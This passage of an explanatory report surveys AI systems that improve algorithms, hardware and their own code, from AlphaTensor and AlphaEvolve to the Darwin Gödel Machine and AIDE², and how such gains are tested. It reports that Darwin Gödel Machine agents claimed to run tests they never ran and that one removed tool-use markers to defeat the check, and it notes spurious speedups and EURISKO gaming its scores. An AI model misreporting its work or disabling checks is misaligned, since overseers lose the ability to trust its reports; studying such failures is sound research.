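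Chae and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the limit, which is that this kind of training reinforces answers the model has produced, so it can never reinforce one that the original model had no chance of producing. Taken strictly, this rules out very little, because a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability. The same reasoning would apply to AlphaZero, whose random starting network could in principle have played any legal game, including a superhuman one. In practice, the limit depends on how rarely the model produces good answers and how well the training can build on partial successes.

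AlphaZero could build on very small successes over tens of millions of games. AlphaProof did something similar when it worked up from easier variations to an Olympiad problem it couldn't solve at first. Solving that problem is better evidence of a new ability than a higher average test score, and it came from the system with the most exact verifier.

The tests on Absolute Zero covered only one method and two small models, and Chae and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently. Leading companies train far larger models and publish little about how they do it. In the published experiments, Absolute Zero's gains grew with model size, and R-Zero's larger models improved for longer before their performance also declined. None of these systems improved through self-play for anywhere near the 40 days of AlphaGo Zero's longest run.

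## Has AI already improved the algorithms and hardware that AI runs on?

Yes, although most of the published gains are small. AI systems have designed neural networks, found faster ways to multiply matrices, discovered a learning rule that beats human-designed ones, and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. These results belong to the research loop because they change parts of an AI system that stayed fixed while AlphaZero trained. In each case, people chose which part to improve and supplied a way to measure success.

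### Neural architecture search

People chose the number and type of layers in AlphaZero's network, but in neural architecture search, a program makes those choices. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google described an early version in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They trained one network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. Their system built and trained each network, tested it on images it had not seen, and used its accuracy as the controller's reward.

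The controller tried 12,800 designs, with 800 graphics chips training them in parallel. The best one misclassified 3.65% of images on a standard test, about as many as the best human designs of the time. The New York Times reported on this line of work under the headline "Building A.I. That Can Build A.I." But the controller never designed a better controller, and it could only combine building blocks that Zoph and Le had given it.

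Later methods cut the computation needed about a thousandfold by letting the candidate networks share parameters. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that picking designs at random did about as well as the leading search methods on two standard tests. Much of the credit therefore belonged to the people who chose the building blocks. Architecture search still produced useful networks, especially for image recognition on phones. Human researchers designed the transformer, the basis of today's language models, in 2017.

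### AlphaTensor and matrix multiplication

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The textbook method needs eight multiplications for two 2×2 matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it needs more additions. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

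Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such shortcuts into a single-player game. Their program, AlphaTensor, is a modified AlphaZero. The game goes like this:

1. It starts with a three-dimensional block of zeros and ones, called a tensor. The block records which pairs of entries from the two matrices have to be multiplied, and which entry of the answer each product goes into.
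2. On each turn, the player writes three lists of numbers. The first picks a combination of entries from one matrix, the second picks a combination from the other, and the third determines where their product goes in the answer. The program subtracts the resulting pattern from the block.
3. Each turn costs one point, because it stands for one multiplication. The game ends when the block contains only zeros. A player who runs out of turns first pays a penalty.

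Any game that reaches all zeros gives a correct way to multiply the matrices, so the rules verify a result as reliably as the rules of Go do. Strassen's method solves the 2×2 game in seven turns.

AlphaTensor uses its network to guide a tree search and then learns from the search, as AlphaZero does. But it has no opponent to keep the difficulty matched to its skill, and it usually has more than a trillion possible moves, so its search considers only a sample of moves that the network suggests. Fawzi and colleagues also gave it five million practice problems. They made each problem by picking random moves and adding up their patterns, which gave a starting block with a known solution. Training took about a week, with 1,600 copies of the program playing games.

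AlphaTensor's most famous result was a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications. It works only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, so it is no use for training ordinary neural networks. In standard arithmetic, AlphaTensor cut the multiplications needed to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. The researchers combined its solutions to improve the records for more than 70 larger problems.

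Fewer multiplications do not always save time, because a chip also has to do additions and move data around. Fawzi and colleagues therefore trained another version with a reward for running quickly on a particular chip. They tried it on an Nvidia graphics chip and a Google TPU, using matrices with 8,192 rows and columns. It found methods for both chips that ran faster than the standard routine and Strassen's. DeepMind put the gain over the standard routine at 10–20%. The new methods used as many multiplications as Strassen's and more additions, but the chip's software could combine the steps more efficiently. A method tuned for one chip worked less well on the other.

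In this case, an AlphaZero-style program sped up an operation that neural networks depend on. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists it among "minor examples" of partly automated AI research. The results were described in Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine, as "more theoretical than practical at this point".

Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer beat AlphaTensor's record for 5×5 matrices in the 0-and-1 arithmetic. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system built on language models, improved the best known results for 14 matrix sizes. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system found a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in that setting in 56 years.

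In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that the 48-multiplication method had much practical value. The method uses complex numbers, and one complex multiplication takes three ordinary ones, so the true count for ordinary matrices could be anywhere from 50 to 144. The technology site Tech Jack Solutions reported a later version that needs only fractions, which answers this objection.

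Davis also writes that DeepMind conceded AlphaTensor was a dead end because the company could not extend the program beyond matrix multiplication. But *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reused the idea of finding algorithms through a single-player game, and found faster ways to sort data.

### A learning rule that a machine discovered

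AlphaTensor's own learning rule stayed fixed, although researchers had long wanted to automate the design of such rules too. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues) called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts. Two years later, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* still described attempts to find learning rules with little built-in structure as unsuccessful.

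Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, a web page that accompanies their paper in *Nature*, describe a system that did it. Their learning rule, DiscoRL, is itself a neural network, which they call the meta-network. It takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent's parameters should change. The system discovers the rule as follows:

1. The meta-network starts with random parameters, so at first it is useless as a learning rule.
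2. A large population of agents uses it to learn. Each agent plays in its own environment, such as a video game.
3. The system measures how well the agents play and calculates which small changes to the meta-network would have helped them learn to play better.
4. It makes those changes and repeats the process.

If the agents would have scored higher by reacting more strongly to a surprising reward, the next version of the rule will make them react a little more strongly. Since all the agents share one rule, a change that helps in one game but hurts in most others will tend not to last.

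The agents also make extra predictions that have no meaning at the start, and the meta-network determines what they come to represent. Oh and colleagues later found that some had become predictions of large rewards, and others of how varied the agent's future choices would be.

The first version, Disco57, came from agents playing 57 Atari games. According to the *Nature* paper, it beat all existing rules on those games, including MuZero's. That comparison favours Disco57, which was developed on the same games. A fairer test is to use the finished rule to train new agents on games that weren't used to discover it. Disco57 also beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of such games with randomly generated levels.

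Oh and colleagues made a second version, Disco103, by adding ProcGen and a set of 3D tasks to the discovery process. They tested both versions on three more unseen games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The rules worked well despite very different screens and controls, though they were competitive rather than the best on some tests. They also worked for larger networks than the ones used to discover them, and including more varied games in the discovery process produced better rules.

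DiscoRL is the closest that self-play research has come to producing a better learner. One of its researchers, David Silver, led the work on AlphaZero. A meta-network produces DiscoRL's learning rule, whereas people had to write AlphaZero's. But people also wrote the method that trains the meta-network, and it stayed the same throughout. The published experiments show a single round of discovery. Researchers could make the process recursive by using DiscoRL to help discover the next rule and seeing whether a better one emerged sooner. The experiments also used games with clear scores, so they do not show that the rule would improve language model training.

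### AlphaEvolve's gains at Google

AlphaTensor and DiscoRL each handle one kind of problem, but AlphaEvolve can work on almost any program whose output a computer can score. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes the scoring code. AlphaEvolve shows several of the best programs so far to a Gemini model, which proposes an edit. AlphaEvolve runs and scores the edited program, then stores it in a database from which it draws later examples. The database keeps a variety of programs so that the search does not settle on one idea too early.

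Novikov and colleagues applied it to four parts of Google's computing:

| Part | What AlphaEvolve changed | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | The formula that ranks machines for each new job | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered |
| Gemini training | How a matrix multiplication is split into smaller pieces | That operation 23% faster, total training time down 1% |
| Running transformers on graphics chips | Low-level code for attention, a central operation in transformers | 32% faster, and 15% for the steps around it |
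| TPU design | Unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit | No figure published |

The data-centre formula deals with machines that have run out of memory but have idle processors, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve developed it in a simulator. Before using it everywhere, Google tested it on recent workloads that had not been used to develop it. By May 2025, it had been in use for over a year, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Google preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it.

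In the Gemini result, a large gain in one part became a small gain overall. If the operation ran 1.23 times as fast, it took about 19% less time. Since that saved only 1% of total training time, the operation must have taken up about 5% of the total, and even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that.

The new TPU circuit passed its checks and went into the design of an upcoming chip. However, Google's ordinary design software also found the same simplification independently, so AlphaEvolve only found it earlier.

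AlphaEvolve also saves engineers' time, so they get improvements sooner and can work on something else. Novikov and colleagues write that it cut the work on the matrix operation from several months to days, while Google DeepMind's announcement gives the original time as weeks.

AlphaEvolve helped train Gemini faster, and AlphaEvolve itself works better with a stronger language model. In tests on matrix multiplication, it did worse when it could use only a small one. Novikov and colleagues also suggest, as a future step, training the next Gemini model on AlphaEvolve's discoveries, much as AlphaZero's network learns from its search. They call the gains from this feedback loop so far "moderate" and write that each cycle takes months.

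This is bounded self-refinement as Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define it in their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, because AlphaEvolve improves programs against a fixed outside measure. People still decide what to measure, and that can be hard. Google DeepMind reported that it could set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes many months of effort to find constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Davis was impressed by the gains at Google but wanted to know how much human time, computing and failed effort went into AlphaEvolve's results.

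### AlphaEvolve since 2025

AlphaEvolve has since become a regular tool for designing TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, described a circuit it designed as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of chips. In two days, AlphaEvolve also found better rules for deciding which data to keep in a chip's fast memory, a task that used to take people months. Google DeepMind gave no figures for how much either change improved performance.

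Some outside customers report much larger gains than Google's 1%. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, made some of its models about four times faster to train and use. Part of the difference may be that Google's engineers had already worked hard on Gemini's training code, so it had fewer easy improvements left.

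Google Cloud began offering AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 and made it generally available in July 2026 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, updated announcement). Others have built open versions, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Another open version, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. The method therefore does not depend on Google's private software, but it still needs a capable language model and a good way to score the results.

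### The dispute over chip placement

Google's best-known claim about AI and hardware is older than AlphaEvolve and concerns chip layout. A chip contains large blocks, mostly memory, and arranging them poorly makes the wires longer and the chip slower. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *Nature* a program, later named AlphaChip, that places the blocks one at a time like moves in a game. Its reward depends on the estimated wire length and crowding of the finished layout. They reported that it matched or beat human engineers and took less than six hours. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPUs.

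Critics argued that Google had not compared AlphaChip with strong enough alternatives. In 2023 a team led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's public code and found that it generally did worse than both a commercial tool and simulated annealing, an older method that tries random changes and mostly keeps the helpful ones. The team also found that AlphaChip benefited from starting positions from commercial software. The chip researcher Igor Markov, who worked for a company that sells such software, argued that the *Nature* paper's main claims did not hold up.

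Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that Kahng's team had not run the method properly. They said the team had skipped the program's practice on earlier chips, used far less computing power, and stopped training too early. They also said that the starting positions made no difference in their tests. Kahng's team pointed to the instructions for Google's code, which had reported comparable results without the practice on earlier chips. *Nature* investigated the complaints and did not retract the paper, but added an addendum.

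Google's use of AlphaChip shows that the tool's layouts are good enough for real chips, but not that they are better than what the best alternative tool would have produced. Testing that would require running both tools on the same TPU designs, which Google keeps secret. AI has therefore helped lay out the chips that train AI, but outsiders cannot tell how much it improved them.

### How small gains add up

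Suppose a system like AlphaEvolve cuts training time by 1% in each round. After ten rounds, training takes 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 of the original time, so it is about 1.11 times as fast. If each cut is instead half the size of the last (1%, then 0.5%, then 0.25%), the total saving never exceeds about 2%, however many rounds there are.

Such gains barely shorten the loop itself. If the first round takes six months and each later round takes 1% less time than the one before, ten rounds take about 57 months instead of 60. This assumes that every part of a round speeds up as much as training does. The real saving would be smaller, because engineers also need time to check and install each change.

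Algorithmic progress from all sources has been much faster. Cunningham and colleagues estimated a 700-fold saving since GPT-2, or about 2.5-fold a year. Matching one year of that progress would take more than 90 separate cuts of 1%.

A system that finds small gains with little effort could still make a large difference by finding many of them. Fifty 1% cuts in training time in one year would make training 1.65 times as fast. Google DeepMind's 2026 update lists many new uses of AlphaEvolve but gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it is unclear whether later gains have been larger or smaller than the first.

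## Does an agent that improves its own code get better at improving it?

An agent that improves its own code sometimes gets better at improving it. Many AI agents now rewrite their own code and score higher on tests afterwards, but only a handful of studies have given an original agent and its improved version the same system to improve. Most of those studies found that the improved version did modestly better. In the best-known cases, the agents changed only the code around a language model, not the model itself.

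### A test for recursion

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is the code, prompts and tools that let the model act. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses "improver" for whatever proposes changes to a system, tests them and decides which to keep. The improver can be a separate program that never changes or part of the agent it changes.

Researchers can test whether an improver has become better by giving its earlier and later versions the same fresh system to work on, with the same budget, and testing the two results on new tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call this a swap test in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. Suppose a fresh agent solves 40% of a set of problems. The earlier improver raises that to 46% and the later one to 50%, each using $1,000 of computing. The later one is then the better improver, at least from that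 starting point.

A rising task score does not show whether an agent is getting better at improving its code, because the improver and the system it works on change together. Suppose an agent raises its own score from 20% to 30% in the first round and from 80% to 82% in the tenth. It may have become worse at making improvements, or it may have become better but had only harder ones left to make. Even an improver that never changes can appear to speed up if an early change to the system makes later ones easier. Chen and colleagues prove that if the state of the system completely determines its improver, more rounds of the same process cannot distinguish between these explanations. Distinguishing between them requires pairing an improver with a system other than its own.

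Scores can rise even when nothing improves. Suppose a program tries 99 useless changes and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. It will keep about four of them on average, by luck alone. If the random error in each score is typically 2 points, the apparent gain at the end averages 5 points. Testing the final system on new tasks can show that this gain isn't real, but it still measures only how well the system does those tasks, not how well it improves code.

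### EURISKO and the original Gödel machine

Computer scientists have dreamed of self-improving software since the field began, according to *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015). One of the first serious attempts was EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University around 1980. EURISKO stored its heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "look at extreme cases", in the same form as the concepts they applied to, so they could modify one another and create new ones. In 1981 and 1982, it helped Lenat win the national championship of a space-battle game using strange fleets that human players had not considered. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%.

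EURISKO scored each heuristic's worth and raised the score when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery. One new heuristic soon had almost the highest possible score, but Lenat found that it only added its own name to the list of heuristics credited with each valuable discovery. EURISKO's self-modification never became self-sustaining. Lenat decided that the program lacked common-sense knowledge, and he spent the following decades building a huge database of it by hand.

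In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter design, the Gödel machine, a program that contains a formal description of itself, its surroundings and its goal. It changes its code only after finding a proof that the change would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone. The change can affect any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs, so in theory the design is fully recursive.

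Nobody knows how to prove that a new prompt will make a language model write better software. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues note in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) that modern successors to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine use tests instead of proofs. Testing makes self-modification practical, but it gives up the Gödel machine's guarantee that every change is an improvement.

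### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the best-known successor, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in 2025. It maintains an archive of coding agents, which at first contains a single simple one. Each round has four steps:

1. **Selection.** The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. **Self-edit.** A language model reads records of the parent's failures and suggests a change. The parent then edits a copy of its own harness to make that change.
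3. **Benchmark.** The edited agent attempts programming tasks, and automatic tests check its answers.
4. **Archive.** The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The system keeps weaker agents because a change that doesn't help at first may lead to one that does. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful edits included more precise tools for viewing and changing files, and a procedure for generating several solutions and choosing among them. The language model's weights stayed the same.

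The case for calling this recursive is that editing a harness is a programming task, so a better programmer should be better at editing its own harness. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing evolving agents with a version in which the original agent made all the edits. The evolving agents reached higher scores, which suggests that letting the improver change helped over the whole run. But the two versions were soon editing different agents, so this was not a swap test. A later system, HyperAgents, can also rewrite its procedure for proposing changes. Its researchers moved the evolved improver to new tasks together with the evolved problem-solving agent, so Chen and colleagues do not count that as a swap test either.

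The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents sometimes reported running tests they had never run, so the researchers added markers to the record of real tool use and scored agents on how rarely they made false reports. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which disabled the check without solving the problem. 虎嗅网's *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026) mentions this evasion in arguing that the verifier limits how far such systems can improve. EURISKO's name-adding heuristic had exploited its scoring system in much the same way four decades earlier.

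### AIDE²: eight days of unattended work

In July 2026 the start-up Weco AI announced AIDE², which uses one research agent to rewrite another. The inner agent works on AI research tasks, such as training a model or improving another agent's harness. The outer agent studies earlier versions of the inner agent and their scores, then proposes a rewrite of its code. AIDE² keeps the rewrite only if the new version's solutions score higher on data it cannot see. Every version gets the same amount of money for each task, so none can score higher by spending more on computing.

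In eight days without human intervention, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, exceeding the 0.749 scored by Weco's production agent, which people had spent two years developing.

The original inner agent always built on its best solution so far and put its entire history into every prompt. The final version, AIDE85, alternates among five styles of solution, using a rule related to the exploration bonus in AlphaZero's search. Every five steps, it also tries a different style on the best solution, in case the current approach has reached a dead end. Its prompts contain short summaries instead of the full history. They are about seven times shorter on one benchmark and 50 times shorter on two others, which lets the agent make more attempts.

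The number of rewrites that AIDE² kept is weak evidence of progress. Its three complete runs kept seven, four and two, while about four of 99 useless changes would be kept by chance under the simple assumptions above. Results on four benchmarks not used to choose the rewrites are much better evidence. AIDE85 matched or beat the production agent on all four, including a weather forecasting benchmark unlike any of the tasks used for selection. An earlier version, AIDE47, did better than AIDE85 on two of them, so the later rewrites did not help everywhere.

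AIDE85 also cheated less. In a separate set of tasks, agents had to speed up small pieces of code, and Srikanth and colleagues checked whether the speedup remained when they used the code in real training. The speedup was spurious in 55% of cases for the original agent, 39% for the production agent and 32% for AIDE85.

All these gains came from changes to the inner agent's harness. The outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner agent used Gemini 3 Flash throughout, and neither model's weights changed. Weco's production agent was the outer agent for all eight days, so the outer harness did not change either. The main run therefore shows a fixed agent making another agent better at AI research, which does not meet the swap test's definition of recursion.

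Weco ran a swap test, which it calls the ignition test. AIDE47 and the production agent each tried to improve a copy of AIDE47, in three runs of 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 with AIDE47 as the improver and 0.782 with the production agent. AIDE47 reached its final range in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They say more runs would be too expensive.

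According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), Weco claims Level 1, "Net Positive", on the scale in its July report. This level means sustained gains that carry over to new tasks and beat a fair human baseline on a fixed budget. Weco does not claim Level 2, "Ignition", at which the improved agent would also be better at making improvements. Noqta quotes Weco as writing that "we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system".

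### Letting the evaluator improve too

AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine both rely on fixed tests. Once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can measure, improvement slows or stops, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). Researchers can write harder tests, but some work, such as writing a scientific paper, has no automatic test.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the evaluators evolve alongside the agents. During each period, one fixed AI evaluator grades all the agents while the system develops rival evaluators. A rival replaces it at the end of the period only if it does better on a separate set of examples with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected. If one does, the system deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator, because they are no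 longer comparable. Without the known answers, agents and evaluators could end up rewarding each other for bad work.

On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, Iacob and colleagues combined the usual tests with an evolving AI code reviewer. They compared the resulting harness with one that evolved under a fixed evaluator and with a simple standard harness. All three used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose weights did not change. The table shows the share of unseen tasks each one solved, depending on how much reasoning the model did:

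| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The system can edit its agents, its evaluators and the part that proposes changes. The experiment compares evolving evaluators with fixed ones, and it shows that better feedback can keep a search going after it would otherwise have stalled. It does not show whether the system also got better at proposing changes, because it does not compare an early improver with a later one.

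### How often researchers test the improver

Chen and colleagues reviewed the studies posted by mid-October 2026 that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a similar one, and found 90 that applied the label to their own working systems. Only 20 of these (22%) ran the whole process at least twice and properly tested the results, so many of the reported gains could come from one lucky run. An AI assistant did much of the initial classification. In a random sample that people checked, the share was 14%.

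Some systems described as self-improving are modest. For example, *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alibaba system that improves its written instructions, skills and memory of past tasks, while the model and the rest of the harness stay fixed. With one model, these changes raised its success rate on unseen legal tasks from 30% to 55%.

Of the 90 studies, 26 claimed that their improver had become better, and 23 of those included some comparison related to the claim. Only four ran a swap test with matched budgets. Weco is not among the 26 because it makes no such claim, but its ignition test belongs beside the four:

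| Improvers compared | What both had to improve | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MetaRSI's original and updated improvers | The same released system | Updated one added 7.2 points, original 4.9 |
| STOP's original and self-rewritten improvers | The same first solutions to the same tasks | Mixed |
| A skill updater before and after learning | The same written skill | Later one better |
| Two generations of a language model | Workflows for the same tasks | Later one better |
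| Weco's production agent and AIDE47 | AIDE47 | Inconclusive |

The clearest positive result comes from MetaRSI, which changes the data and procedures used in training. Its updated improver achieved nearly one and a half times the gain of the original on the same system with the same budget. STOP, introduced by Eric Zelikman and colleagues in 2023, is a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs and then itself. The rewritten version worked better than the original with GPT-4 but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5.

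So improvers can get better, at least by one step. Chen and colleagues say that showing such gains compound would take repeated swap tests in which the advantage grows. Two other studies compared improvers from several successive rounds and also found gains, but neither clearly stated that the budgets were equal. A system that hasn't been tested this way might still pass, and the cost that stopped Weco from running more tests would discourage other small teams too.

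### How far can the harness go if the model stays fixed?

Optimists can point out that harness improvements are useful and carry over to later systems. *SoL-Pi* (Han, 2026) reports that automated research found four harness changes that together cut the amount of text coding agents process by 45–49%, at about the same performance, so each later experiment takes less computation. *Agentic Harness Engineering* describes an automatically evolved harness that raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of computer tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0% and also worked with models from other families. Users can therefore keep at least some of the improvements they have already found when a company releases a better model.

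Sceptics reply that a harness can only make better use of what the model can already do. In the DeepSWE results, the harness evolved under a changing evaluator beat the standard one by 13.3 points at low reasoning effort but only 2.7 at high effort. The harness evolved under a fixed evaluator did slightly worse than the standard one at high effort. The model could apparently have achieved much of the gain by thinking longer. This does not establish a hard limit, because scores near the top of a test have less room to rise and the search used low effort. But *Agentic Harness Engineering* also found that the gains from useful edits did not simply add together, because the edits interfered with one another.

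Improving only the harness is like tuning AlphaZero's search without retraining its network. Some newer systems retrain the model too. *ScienceBuddy* (Yang, 2026) describes a research assistant that first improves its harness, then trains its model while using the better harness. *RecurSciBench* (2026) lists another system, SIA, that can update both.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Tang, 2026), a model designs teams of agents, searches for the arrangement that works best, and then trains on records of that team's work. After two cycles, a 27-billion-parameter model achieved 1.2 to 1.6 times as much performance per token (a word-sized piece of text) it produced. This training changes the model's weights, so a fixed model no longer limits the process. But the model also judges its own work during the search, so it could reinforce its own mistakes.

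The gains could go further if agents could also invent better ways to train models. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) counts improvements to the training pipeline as part of recursive self-improvement because they lead to a better successor model. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests this ability with ten research projects, each with a working training algorithm. An agent has four hours to write a better algorithm, and its code then has up to twelve hours to run. The original algorithm scores 0.1, and the best possible result scores 1.0.

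The average score was 0.166. The best of the six systems reached 0.250, about a sixth of the way from the original algorithm to the optimum. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, the 122 that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, while the other 141 averaged 0.126. With more reasoning effort, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%.

*AI4AI-Bench* changes the weights of the models in the research projects but not the agents' own, and it does not test successive generations of improvers. Its results date from August 2026, and stronger models have come out since. Agents could already improve on working training algorithms by then, though usually not by much, and they did best when they worked on the learning method.

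## Does AI research give feedback as clear as a game of Go?

Some AI research gives feedback as clear as a game of Go. An agent that speeds up training code can quickly check its work by timing the new version and running the same tests on it. But no quick test can show whether an idea that helps a small model will also help a much larger one, or which question is worth studying next. AlphaZero, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve all relied on fast, dependable checks, which much of AI research lacks.

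### Go and AI research, feature by feature

| Go | Speeding up training code under fixed tests | Open-ended AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Known rules give the position after any move | Running the code shows what it does | Nobody knows what a change to training will do until they try it |
| The result is exact and final | The timing is accurate, but the tests can miss errors | Scores are noisy and people can read them differently |
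| Another game costs almost nothing | Another attempt takes minutes | An experiment on a large model can take weeks |
| The opponent is always equally strong | There is no opponent, and speedups get harder to find | Someone has to choose problems of suitable difficulty |
| The goal never changes | People set the goal in advance | The goal may turn out to be the wrong one |

Because the rules of Go are exact, AlphaZero can look ahead without playing the moves in a real game. A research agent can only predict how an experiment will turn out. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six leading models propose 415 small experiments based on recent papers about language processing. The models forecast each result before a separate agent ran the experiment. Their forecasts beat a guess based on the average success rate, but were not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had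 seen only the paper and the proposals.

Even a finished experiment may not clearly succeed or fail. Four of the proposals tested the claim that a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three AI reviewers read all four results as support for the claim, but only three of the proposals met their own criteria for success. Those three had required a difference of 5 percentage points, and the fourth had required 8.

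A better score can also come from luck. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent tune the training code of a small language model. In two days it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy judged the improvements real, but the changes that scored well included new random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. A lucky seed raises one run's score without improving the training method.

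Each of those trials took about five minutes on one chip. AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn chess, and a single chip would need about 420 years to run that many five-minute trials. Cunningham and Shetty think agents will find it relatively hard to improve pre-training, the long first stage of training a language model, because testing whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive.

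AlphaZero's opponent improves as AlphaZero does, but research problems don't change in difficulty to match the researcher's ability. Once an agent has found the easy improvements to a piece of code, the remaining ones may all be too hard for it. In mathematics and programming, a proposer can write problems of suitable difficulty for a solver, but a good problem in AI research also has to be worth solving.

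Finally, a research goal can stop being worth pursuing. Chen, Wang and Qu discuss this as "frame lock-in" in their survey of self-improvement research. A company could spend a year raising its models' scores on a benchmark that no longer predicts how useful the models are. Even if every score were accurate, the company could not detect the problem from the scores.

### Four kinds of verifier

Chen, Wang and Qu rank verifiers by how far one can trust them:

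1. **Formal checkers**, such as the proof checker Lean, accept only correct results.
2. **Execution** means running code, tests or benchmarks. It is reliable but incomplete, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong.
3. **Learned judges** are models that score other models' work. They agree with people about 80% of the time in one well-known comparison, but they tend to favour longer answers and their own writing.
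4. **A model's own signals** include its confidence and how often its answers agree. They are the cheapest to collect and the easiest to fool.

Among the 1,250 papers in the survey, systems with verifiers near the top of this list tended to improve the most. Chen, Wang and Qu call this an observed pattern, not a measured law.

Errors in judging ideas matter a lot when good ideas are rare. Suppose an agent has 1,000 ideas and 10 are good. A judge that accepts 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones will accept 9 good ideas and 99 bad ones, so only about 8% of the accepted ideas are good.

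Models that rely entirely on their own judgement soon stop making progress. In one experiment in the survey, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount they changed per round fell by 55%, and they mostly reworded what they had already written. After a single outside check in the third round, they started making progress again.

Running code is enough to check whether it has become faster, but assessing whether a finding is new and important requires a learned judge or a person. ResearchArena, a test in which coding agents carry out whole research projects, shows that a learned judge can be misleading. AI reviewers that read only the finished papers scored the best agent's work as highly as the average human submission to a leading AI conference. Reviews that also examined the code and results behind the papers showed that these scores were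 too generous, as did further review by people.

### What checking costs

In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured how much agents spend on improving themselves compared with doing their work. They gave agents several series of programming and computer tasks and let the agents learn from finished tasks before starting later ones. The models' weights stayed fixed.

Three of the methods they tested, Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, try out changes to an agent's harness or written skills by running it on earlier tasks again. This checking used between 75% and 94% of the tokens that the methods spent on improvement. Zhang and colleagues compared them with a much simpler method, in which the agent keeps one short note and revises it after failures, without testing whether the new version is better. These are the results for 89 computer tasks with the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash:

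| Method | Tasks solved | Total tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 69.7% | 186 |
| One short note | 78.7% | 215 |
| Meta-Harness | 77.5% | 763 |
| RRSI | 74.2% | 606 |
| EvoSkill | 71.9% | 899 |

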